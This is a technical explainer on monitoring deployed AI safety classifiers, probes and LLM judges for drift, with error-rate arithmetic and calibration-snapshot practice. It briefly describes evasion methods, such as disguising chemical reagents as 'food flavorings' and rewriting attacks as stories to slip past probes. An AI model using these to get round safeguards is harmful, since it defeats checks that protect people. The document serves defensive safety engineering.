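# Monitoring deployed AI safety gates for drift instead of relying on a fixed threshold

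## What a safety gate is and what its threshold assumes

A safety gate is an automatic check on content entering or leaving an AI system. It scores content, such as a user's request, the model's reply or a retrieved document, and blocks, flags or escalates it when the score reaches a chosen value, called the threshold. Companies that offer large language models to the public run these gates because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not reliably stopped people who try to get around the refusals.

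Engineers choose the threshold before launch, using one set of data and one version of each model involved. After launch, users bring new kinds of work, attackers learn, and the company replaces a model or rewrites its policy. Monitoring a gate for drift means checking, for as long as the gate is in service, whether the threshold still produces roughly the error rates its owners accepted when they chose it.

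### Kinds of gate

Most gates contain a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to tell harmful content from harmless content. An input classifier scores the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier scores the reply as the main model produces it. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, used both in 2025 to keep its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also describes more powerful classifiers that reviewed the traffic offline, where they did not have to respond in real time.

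Scoring the two sides of a conversation separately can miss attacks that are visible only when both are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers got the main model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the reply looked harmless to an output classifier that couldn't see the request. They built an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request that prompted it. Red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, found two serious weaknesses in the new design over 226,000 queries, compared with 13 over 695,000 queries for the earlier pair of separate classifiers. The rate per query roughly halved, though an estimate based on only two weaknesses is uncertain.

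A probe is a much smaller classifier that works on the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). The model produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier uses about 8 billion.

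An operator can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models in this role in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, appending the user's text to a fixed detection prompt and parsing the answer as a verdict. A judge that returns only a verdict has no numerical threshold to adjust, so what it flags depends on the wording of the prompt and the version of the model. Other judges return a number, and the operator sets a threshold on it as on any other score.

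Similarity gates use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The operator stores the embeddings of known attacks, and the gate compares each new text's embedding with them, usually by the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the closest match reaches a cutoff of, say, 0.85, the gate acts. The cutoff is meaningful for only one embedding model, because another model will give the same two texts a higher or lower similarity score.

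Large services often chain these parts into a cascade, in which a component that needs little compute screens everything and one that needs more handles the doubtful cases. Kramár and colleagues used a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes text that scores below the lower threshold and flags text that scores above the upper one, and a Gemini judge decides the cases in between. Calling the judge on about 8% of inputs gave a lower error than either component alone, though the error bars were wide.

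### One request, from text to action

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, documents a deployed example, the gate against cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the next release, Fable 5.2, which followed on 9 November, also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Suppose a user uploads a compiled program and asks Fable 5.1 to find a security hole in it. Anthropic's policy for that model permits searching for holes in source code but not in compiled programs, where the technique serves attackers more often, so the gate should act.

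As the model processes the request, a probe scores the model's activations. The probe multiplies them by learned weights and sums the products to get a number called a logit, which the sigmoid function converts to a score between 0 and 1. Probes of this type usually average over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word cannot trigger the gate. In Fable 5.1, the probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it marks as related to cybersecurity. A separately trained language model then scores the escalated conversation, and the two results together determine whether the gate blocks it.

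Cunningham and colleagues describe an earlier system of the same design that they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its final logit is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. As an invented example, if the probe returned 2.0 for the uploaded program and the classifier returned 1.0, the final logit would be 1.55 and the score 0.82. The gate would act on that score if the threshold were 0.80 but let the request through if it were 0.85. When the gate acts, most interfaces to Fable 5.1 send the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which answers instead.

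Cunningham and colleagues ran the Sonnet 4.5 system in shadow mode over December 2025, scoring live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole gate flagged 0.05%, or about one in every 110 escalated exchanges. Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

### Counting the errors

For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 0.1% (the prevalence) are harmful under its current policy. Its gate flags 90% of the harmful requests (the recall) and mistakenly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones (the false-positive rate). One day's traffic then divides as follows.

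| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All requests | 5,895 | 994,105 | 1,000,000 |

The flag rate, the share of all traffic on which the gate acts, is 0.59%. Precision, the share of flagged requests that really are harmful, is 900 out of 5,895, or about 15%. So roughly 17 of every 20 users whom the gate stops have done nothing wrong, even though it errs on only one harmless request in 200. The cause is the prevalence: for each harmful request there are 999 harmless ones on which the gate can make a mistake. In general, with prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

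precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) covers probes for many open models, the best of which flagged 0.01% of benign replies. At that rate, the service would stop about 100 harmless requests a day instead of 4,995, and precision would rise to 90% if recall held. But the benign replies came from test collections, and one of these, Dolly-15k, accounted for a disproportionate share of the false positives. A false-positive rate depends on both the gate and its traffic, so it can change when either does.

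The operator's logs contain only the bottom row of the table. Someone has to label the 5,895 flags to separate the 900 correct ones from the 4,995 false alarms, and search the 994,105 requests that the gate let through to find the 100 misses.

A gate is well calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match the observed frequency of harm, so that about 30 of every 100 requests scored near 0.3 are harmful. Engineers check this with a reliability curve, which plots the observed frequency of harm against the score. A badly calibrated gate may still rank requests in the right order, and a threshold on its scores can work well, but a score of 0.3 doesn't reliably mean a 30% chance of harm.

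### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless requests but lets more harmful ones through. Engineers often choose the threshold by fixing a target false-positive rate. They score a large set of harmless requests and set the threshold so that only the target share reach it. For a target of 0.5% and a set of 20,000 requests, the threshold is the hundredth-highest score. Cunningham and colleagues used this method to set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own production traffic, the classifier refused 0.038%.

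For the first stage of a cascade, they focused instead on limiting missed attacks. They set the threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming, since a false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check. A strict limit on false positives lowers recall, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025. It had given its release candidates a lower false-positive target than the classifiers in its public red-teaming challenge, and warned that, partly for this reason, the deployed system might be less robust than the challenge suggested.

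The alternative is to start from what each error costs. If the score is a calibrated probability, the gate should act when the expected cost of letting the request through is at least the expected cost of stopping it. This puts the threshold at

cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss).

If a miss does 19 times as much damage as a false flag, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. The familiar default of 0.5 is right only when the two errors do equal damage. Engineers can also get thresholds well below 0.5 when they tune for accuracy measures instead of damage. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.15 gave the best F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, for toxic text.

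Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 on missed attacks and 2 on false positives among harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Although the first weight is ten times the second, the weights treat one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false flags in the service described above. This is because one percentage point of false positives there is 9,990 harmless requests, while one percentage point of misses is 10 harmful requests. If prevalence doubled, the same weights would treat one missed attack as about as bad as 50 false flags, so anyone who fixes weights on error rates is making an assumption about prevalence, even if they don't state it.

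When the harm from a miss could be very large and is very uncertain, the owner sometimes sets the threshold much lower. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The company set its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were probably benign, with a larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It went further in biology, blocking almost all queries at launch.

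### What the choice holds constant

However the engineer sets the threshold, it carries over to live traffic only if there is no change in the scoring model, any other model whose activations or embeddings it takes as input, the mix of traffic, the prevalence of harm or the policy that defines harm. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) calls this a stationarity assumption and points out that when it fails, the gate can become less accurate without producing an error message.

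Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data its makers used to set it up. Statisticians distinguish several forms, which affect a gate differently.

In covariate shift, the mix of texts changes but the correct label for each text stays the same. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions. If security questions make up 1% of a service's harmless traffic and coding prompts make up the rest, the overall false-positive rate is 0.76%. If a security firm signs up and raises that share to 10%, the rate rises to 1.3%, even though the probe and the correct label for each request are unchanged.

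Label shift occurs when the share of requests that are harmful (the prevalence) changes, but harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, but measures that depend on prevalence, such as precision, change. If harmful requests in the example rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, the gate catches 1,800 and misses 200, and precision rises from 15% to about 27%. Reviewers who looked only at precision would conclude that the gate had improved, even though it missed twice as many harmful requests.

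Concept shift means that the same text now deserves a different label. Anthropic gives an example in its draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Log4Shell is a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have scored as severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output from the same model would score zero.

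Measurement drift, by contrast, comes from changes to the gate, its embeddings, its judges or its policy text, which can change the scores or labels even when the traffic stays the same. A probe fitted to one model's activations will return different scores on another's, which is why the *SingProbe Technical Report* uses a separate probe for each base model. Changing a judge can also cause drift, since judges often supply the labels. Anthropic used a language model to decide which sessions were purely defensive when counting false positives on defensive security work, and a new version of that grader could change the measured rate even if the gate stayed the same.

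Changes to the policy text can have the largest effect of all. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, and that in the company's tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. A statistician might call part of that change concept shift, because the correct label changed for some texts. The operator, though, needs to know that a drop in flags on that scale would have come from an edit to the rules, with no change in what users were asking.

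These changes usually happen together. The release that replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 changed the model, and therefore the probe's activations, and also made the rule on source code more permissive and updated the classifiers.

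## How a fixed threshold goes out of date

A change in the models, the traffic or the policy can harm a gate in two ways. Sometimes the scores shift but harmful items still outrank harmless ones as often as before, so a new threshold restores the old error rates. In other cases, harmful items outrank harmless ones less often, no threshold restores the old rates, and engineers have to retrain or replace the gate.

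Suppose the example service's logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 among harmless requests, and the same among harmful ones. If recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the threshold and the harmful average are 2.58 and 3.86 above the harmless average, respectively. If an update lowers every logit by 0.5, recall falls to 78% and the gate misses 217 harmful requests a day instead of 100. Total flags drop from 5,895 to about 1,830. Precision rises from 15% to 43%, which is misleading because the gate catches fewer harmful requests. Lowering the threshold by 0.5 restores the original recall and false-positive rate.

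Now suppose the update doesn't change the harmless logits but lowers the average harmful logit to 2.58. Recall falls to 50%. The operator can restore 90% recall by lowering the threshold, but the gate then stops about 98,000 harmless requests a day instead of 4,995.

Researchers measure the order of the scores alone with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. The AUC can also understate the damage to a gate that works at a very low false-positive rate. In the second case above, it falls only from 0.997 to 0.966.

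### Updates to the scoring model

An unannounced update to a scoring model can change how many texts a fixed threshold flags. This happened with Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a comment is. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports rescoring about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored with the API before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, so a gate with its threshold at 0.5 would have flagged 46% fewer of these prompts in 2023 than in 2020. The paper's text gives the drop as 49%.

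Most of this change looks like a shift in the score scale, since about 10,000 prompts fell below 0.5 while 232 rose above it. But if the scores had kept their order, prompts could have crossed 0.5 in only one direction. The update therefore reordered some prompts too, though we can't tell how many from the crossings.

The changes also came quickly. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The share rated toxic changed for 13 of the models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

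Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language change. But *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) notes that it did so without a changelog and without letting users stay on an old version. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective's last day will be 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users migrate. Any gate that still depends on Perspective needs a new scoring model, and a threshold of 0.5 on the old scores will have no particular meaning on the new ones.

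OpenAI gives developers more warning. In the guide to its free moderation models, it says it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Its *Moderations* reference page lists both a name that always points to the latest model and a version dated 26 September 2024, so developers can choose when to upgrade.

That 2024 model changed what the scores meant. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on a developers' forum, quotes the earlier documentation, in which OpenAI warned users not to read the scores as probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that the company calibrated the new scores to reflect how likely the content was to match each category. This was an improvement, but a developer who had found by trial and error that a threshold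 of 0.3 worked well on the old scores had no reason to expect it to work on the new ones.

Language models acting as judges can change even more between versions. The best evidence comes from judges of research papers and essays, so the changes may be larger or smaller for safety content. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave the same 24 papers to two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and told both that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%. Rewording the instructions changed either model's acceptance rate by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay scoring. Each one changed how severely the judge scored, but in no consistent direction, so an operator can't assume that newer judges are stricter.

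Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether scores keep their order when a judge model changes version. They had old and new versions of several judges score machine-learning research proposals, some with flaws that human reviewers had confirmed. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, scores on 48 test proposals became 0.45 standard deviations stricter, but the new judge still separated sound proposals from flawed ones almost as well as the old one. On a larger pool, the two versions disagreed about which side of the decision boundary 33% of the proposals fell on. Adjusting the new scores to match the old scale, using the 48 test proposals, reduced this to 19%. The adjustment preserves the order of the new scores, so it cannot fix disagreements caused by reordering.

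After the update from version 3.1 to 3.2, Mistral-Small, an open model, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so no threshold could separate those proposals. It still wrote a separate, relevant explanation for each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad. An operator reading the explanations might have noticed nothing wrong. The failure was specific to the task, since the same version could still distinguish good from bad when it scored code reviews.

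Staying on a dated model version avoids most of these problems for a while, but it doesn't guarantee constant behaviour, because the software that runs the model can change too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tracked a Claude version that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot. One of the biases the paper measured halved over time, while a related one stayed the same.

### Replacing the model beneath the gate

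When a company replaces the model that supplies a gate's activations or embeddings, the gate receives different numbers. The experiment in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) doesn't support the paper's claim that a tiny change of this kind is enough to reduce a safety classifier to guessing. Leong cites the result as documentation of silent failure.

The experimenters took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from news sites that crowdworkers had rated for toxicity. Two Qwen language models turned each comment into an embedding of 896 or 1,024 numbers, depending on the model. The experimenters scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, on 7,000 of the comments, keeping 2,000 for testing. The classifier's AUC was between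 0.85 and 0.90.

They then left the classifier alone and disturbed the test embeddings to imitate an update. They tried random noise in every coordinate, a fixed offset added to every embedding, and a rotation. A single number, σ, set the size of all three. Below a σ of 0.01 the AUC dropped by less than 5%, but at 0.028 it was 0.4975, no better than guessing. All three disturbances produced a collapse. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors came with a confidence above 0.8. (Two other figures in the paper, an accuracy of 51.7% and a 38.4% share of comments that were both wrong and confident, would make it 80%.)

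The disturbance was much larger than the paper says. Sahoo and colleagues equate a σ of 0.02 with turning the embedding by about 1 degree. But their random noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 coordinates, so its total length is about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, which has length 1. The noise therefore turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.60, and lowers the cosine similarity between a comment's old and new embeddings to 0.86. A typical coordinate in the original embedding has a magnitude of about 0.033, so noise of 0.02 is more than half as large as the values it changes. A classifier might well collapse under that much noise, but that wouldn't show how it handles small updates.

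The result for the fixed offset is harder to believe. Adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same amount to every logit, apart from a slight distortion when the embeddings are scaled back to length 1. The comments stay in almost the same order, so the AUC should barely change. Accuracy could still fall to 50%, because a large enough offset would push nearly every comment to the same side of the threshold, but a new threshold would fix this. The reported collapse in AUC suggests that the code did not follow the formula or that the figures are wrong. The rotation result is doubtful for a similar reason. At a σ of 0.02, the rotation turns an embedding by only about 1.8 degrees, yet the paper shows it doing as much harm as the noise.

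The paper's theory doesn't imply a collapse either. The paper derives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.79 at a σ of 0.02 and claims that classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3. But the ratio compares squared quantities, so a typical logit lies √2.79, or 1.67, standard deviations of noise from the threshold. Noise would move about 5% of comments at that distance across the threshold, far fewer than the half expected at chance.

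Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation and that the size of real drift is unknown. They report that the instruction-tuned Qwen model separated toxic from harmless comments about 20% less well than the base model, and they attribute this to the tuning. But one model has 4 billion parameters and the other has 0.6 billion, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning.

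Random noise can move a logit from one side of the threshold to far on the other side, so a classifier can be both wrong and confident. An operator therefore can't infer much about accuracy from average confidence that is still fairly high.

Replacing the underlying model remains risky because two separately trained models are unlikely to represent the same feature in the same coordinate, so weights fitted to one are close to arbitrary for the other. The probe's scores no longer rank items reliably, and it needs retraining. A lightly fine-tuned successor may preserve much more of the old structure, but the operator can find out only by testing that pair of models on labelled items. For a similarity gate, the operator has to recompute the stored embeddings with the new model, because a similarity between embeddings from two different models is meaningless. The old cutoff will also need replacing.

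### New kinds of harmless traffic

A gate can also go out of date while every model stays the same. Leong ran a small safety classifier, fine-tuned from the DeBERTa language model, on ordinary traffic that included code, conversations and creative writing. The classifier scored 62% of the creative-writing prompts above 0.5, the cutoff for unsafe content. Leong removed these prompts as mislabelled, so some may really have been unsafe. But fiction often contains violence and crime, which a classifier could mistake for a harmful request.

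Even a small amount of such traffic can more than double a gate's false positives. If novelists' creative writing came to make up 1% of the example service's harmless requests, and the gate flagged 62% of it, the overall false-positive rate would rise from 0.5% to 1.1%. The gate would then stop about 11,100 harmless requests a day. Raising the threshold would help only if harmful requests generally scored higher than the fiction.

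Longer prompts can make a gate flag too many harmless requests or miss too many harmful ones. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds of their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested the probes on very long ones, most of them near the models' limit of about a million tokens. They built the long prompts by surrounding a harmless or harmful request with the contents of public code repositories.

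| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False positives, short | False positives, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax (20 heads), highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Selected, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
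| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The way each probe combines its token scores explains most of these results. A harmful request of 1,000 tokens is about 0.1% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely changes an average over the whole prompt. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens will detect the request, but among 900,000 harmless tokens, some will usually score highly too. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, which limits both problems.

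Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Language models used as judges were not always reliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, although the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones.

These error rates come from one threshold per probe, so they don't show whether the probes still score attacks above harmless prompts. If the MultiMax probe still scores long attacks above long harmless prompts, a separate threshold for long prompts might fix it. Otherwise, the probe needs a different design or different training data.

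### A growing corpus

The chance of a false match also grows with the number of stored items a gate compares against. Many services search a set of documents and pass the closest matches to the main model to help it answer. Suppose a gate tries to keep out unrelated material by admitting a document only if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.75 to the user's query. Suppose also that the similarities of unrelated documents are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.10.

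The cutoff is then 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, and any one unrelated document reaches it with a probability of about 3.4 in a million. With *N* unrelated documents, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.0000034)^*N*.

The cutoff fails on 0.3% of queries for a corpus of 1,000 documents, 3.3% for 10,000, 29% for 100,000 and 97% for 1,000,000. An operator who tested it on the smallest corpus would have seen about one failure in 300 queries, but it would fail on almost every query with the largest corpus.

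The same calculation applies to a gate that compares requests with a library of known attacks. With 1,000 stored attacks, the example service would stop about 3,400 harmless requests a day because of chance matches. If its security team kept the library up to date by adding new attacks, and it grew to 10,000, the gate would stop about 33,000 harmless requests a day.

The true percentages could be higher or lower, because real similarities are neither independent nor exactly normal. Near-duplicates add fewer chances of a match than the same number of distinct documents would, while documents on neighbouring topics produce more high similarities than a normal distribution would. But the direction of the change is certain, because adding an item to the store can never make the closest match less similar.

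A higher cutoff can compensate, but the gate then misses some attacks it used to catch. Under the same assumptions, keeping the failure rate at 0.3% with a million stored items would require a cutoff of about 0.88. Reworded attacks that score 0.80 against their nearest stored example would then pass.

### Changes in prevalence

A calibrated score gives the probability that an input is harmful only if harmful inputs are as common in the traffic as they were in the calibration data. Engineers often train and calibrate classifiers on data that is half harmful and half harmless, because real traffic contains so few harmful examples. Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic.

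If live traffic differs from the balanced data only in prevalence, the correction is simple. Write the score *s* as odds, *s* / (1 − *s*), and multiply by the odds of harm in live traffic:

corrected odds = *s* / (1 − *s*) × *p* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the prevalence. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1. At the example service, where *p* is 0.1%, the corrected odds are 1 to 999, so a request with a score of 0.5 has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a chance of about 9%, and the score has to reach 0.999 before harm is as likely as not.

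This affects any threshold an engineer derives from costs. In the earlier cost example, the gate should act at a 5% chance of harm, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.981 on balanced scores. An engineer who set the threshold at 0.05 without correcting the scores would stop requests with a chance of harm as low as about 1 in 19,000.

The right threshold then changes with the prevalence. If harmful requests doubled to 0.2% of traffic, the threshold would fall from 0.981 to 0.963. The correction preserves the order of the scores, so a new threshold is enough if the new harmful requests resemble the old ones. They may not, since a sudden rise in attacks often means that someone has found a new method.

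### New policies and new attackers

When a company changes its policy, a new threshold is enough only if the gate's scores already separate what the new rule allows from what it blocks. If the company decides to tolerate mild insults but still block severe ones, and the gate already gives severe insults higher scores, the engineers can raise the threshold. But the new rule may depend on a distinction that the gate never learned. Fable 5.1's distinction between source code and compiled programs could be an example. A gate that scored only how closely a request concerned security holes would give both the same score, so its makers would have to retrain it with new labels.

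Unlike the other causes, attackers respond to the gate. They keep the requests that pass and abandon those that fail, so a growing share of harmful traffic consists of requests that the gate scores too low. Kramár and colleagues imitated one step of this process by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each short attack as part of a story. Their selected probe missed 8.6% of the original attacks and 42% of the rewritten ones.

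Lowering the threshold can catch some of these attacks, but the gate will also stop more harmless stories. Once attackers find wording that scores no higher than ordinary traffic, no threshold can separate the two, and only new training data or a different kind of gate will help. Even those fixes may not last, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

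## Recording a reference state with calibration snapshots

Pozzobon and colleagues could measure the change in Perspective's scores only because other researchers had published their prompts along with the scores from 2020. An operator needs a similar record to make the same comparison for a safety gate. A calibration snapshot is a dated record of one gate version's scores on a sample of live traffic and on a fixed set of labelled items, called the replay set. Because the replay items never change, a lasting difference in their scores must come from the gate or from something it depends on.

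### What a snapshot contains

| Part | What to record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Gate, monitored model, embedding model, prompt, policy and judge | Listing what differs between two snapshots |
| Threshold | The value in force for each product and each stage of a cascade | Reconstructing past decisions |
| Replay scores | The raw score of every replay item | Finding which items moved and trying other thresholds |
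| Error rates | Recall and false-positive rate by language, product and type of harm | Finding failures that an average hides |
| Live scores | The number of requests scored and the quantiles of their scores | Comparing later traffic |
| Live sample | The text of some requests, where privacy rules allow | Scoring the same traffic with a later version |

Engineers need each item's score because a summary metric can hide a large change. *SLM-Mod* (2024) compared the May and August 2024 releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o as moderators of the same Reddit comments. Accuracy fell only from 67.7% to 65.8%, but recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7%. The August release missed 2,166 comments that the May release had correctly moderated. Engineers with item-level records could list and read those comments.

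A threshold in a snapshot is of little use without the name of the embedding model behind it. API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation for a commercial similarity gate, reports a test of five embedding models on 1 September 2026. Every ordinary request scored below 0.55 with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, but a cutoff of 0.55 would have blocked 55% of them with Google's gemini-embedding-001.

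The same test shows why error rates should be broken down by language. With text-embedding-3-large and an English list of banned examples, the median attack scored 0.487 in English and 0.378 in Chinese. The cutoff was 0.43, so the gate would have missed at least half of the Chinese attacks. Translating the list into Chinese raised the Chinese median to 0.463.

For live scores, the upper tail matters most. The example service's gate acts on 0.59% of traffic, so its threshold sits near the 99.4th percentile, and changes there barely affect the mean or median. The snapshot should therefore include the 99th, 99.5th and 99.9th percentiles. It should also include the count of scored requests, which can reveal a gate that isn't running. API7 describes an old fault in which an empty setting stopped its gateway from loading a policy, so the policy screened nothing while the dashboard listed it as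 active.

For the same reason, replay items should take the same path through the system as users' requests. API7's test panel scores text against the saved settings, so it can't confirm that the policy covers live traffic. A conversation pasted into the panel as one text may also score differently than it would as the separate messages that the gateway screens.

If privacy rules forbid keeping users' text, the operator can still log the score, threshold and model version, as API7's gateway does. But without the text, the operator can't later score that traffic with a new version of the gate.

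### Building the replay set

A replay set needs clearly harmful, clearly harmless and borderline items, each labeled according to a dated version of the policy.

Harmful items in the replay set should vary in approach as well as topic. All five embedding models in API7's test caught every attack that closely paraphrased a banned example, so a replay set made by lightly rewording known attacks would have put recall at 100%. But four of the models caught only 13% to 40% of attacks that pursued the same goal in unrelated words. The test included only 15 attacks of each type.

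Most of the harmless items should come from ordinary traffic, in roughly the proportions that users send, to give a realistic false-positive rate. A separate group should contain harmless requests that look dangerous. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models, language models trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. WildGuard was among the most accurate on their mixed benchmarks, but it wrongly flagged 23% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito". *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models' scores also vary between paraphrases of the same text, most of all in small models, so engineers can include several wordings of each important item.

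When a model changes, its outputs on borderline items change first. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) explains why this happens in language models run at a temperature near zero, where the model almost always outputs its top-scoring token. Even a tiny change to the model can decide between two tied tokens, but a small change doesn't affect the output if one token is far ahead. Similarly, if a gate's threshold is 0.80, an item that scores 0.79 will cross it long before one that scores 0.30.

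However, borderline verdicts can also change when nothing else has. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to repeat Wikipedia pages, some of them 100 times. The model always refused "History of abortion" and never refused "Skilled worker", but it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, so a single query would have had a one-in-four chance of recording no refusal. Engineers should score borderline items several times and store the spread of the scores.

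The replay set must stay out of the gate's training data. A classifier trained on replay items may keep scoring them correctly while it gets worse on other inputs. Engineers can search each new training set for copies and close paraphrases of replay items. They also need to keep the items out of judges' prompts and out of a similarity gate's list of known attacks, where each item would match its own copy and score about 1. Repeatedly adjusting the gate until it does well on the replay set causes a milder version of the same problem. Engineers can detect this by testing the gate on a portion of the set that they kept out of the adjustments.

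Even a well-protected replay set becomes outdated as attacks, users' work and the policy change. But if engineers replace the old items, they can't compare results with earlier snapshots. It is better to keep a frozen core, add dated batches of new items and report each batch separately. When the policy changes, reviewers can relabel the core and keep both sets of labels.

### When to take a snapshot

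Operators should take snapshots on a schedule and before and after every version change. Sahoo and colleagues call for labelled checks at every model update, which is good advice even though the drift they simulated was far larger than they described. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) also recommends continuously monitoring thresholds and sensitivity to each category of content.

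The snapshot has to be taken before a change, because the old version may disappear without much notice. During the essay-scoring study in *LLM Judges as Raters*, the provider withdrew one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4. All 12 of the study's routine test requests to it failed, and the study has almost no English scores from it.

In the same study, rescoring 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest change took about 100. Estimating a false-positive rate of 0.5% takes thousands of harmless items, so a service might run a few dozen items every hour to detect changes and the full replay set every week to estimate that rate.

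The first snapshot should include at least two runs of the same version. The differences between them show how much scores vary by chance.

### Measuring calibration

To draw a gate's reliability curve, engineers sort the *N* labelled items into bins by score, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. For each bin *m*, they calculate the average score *s*ₘ and the fraction of items that are harmful, *h*ₘ. They then plot *h*ₘ against *s*ₘ, and a perfectly calibrated gate gives a diagonal line. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from that line, weighted by the number of items *n*ₘ in each bin:

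ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*h*ₘ − *s*ₘ|.

Suppose 800 items have an average score of 0.02 and 4% of them are harmful, while 200 items have an average score of 0.90 and 70% are harmful. The gaps between average score and harmful fraction are 0.02 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

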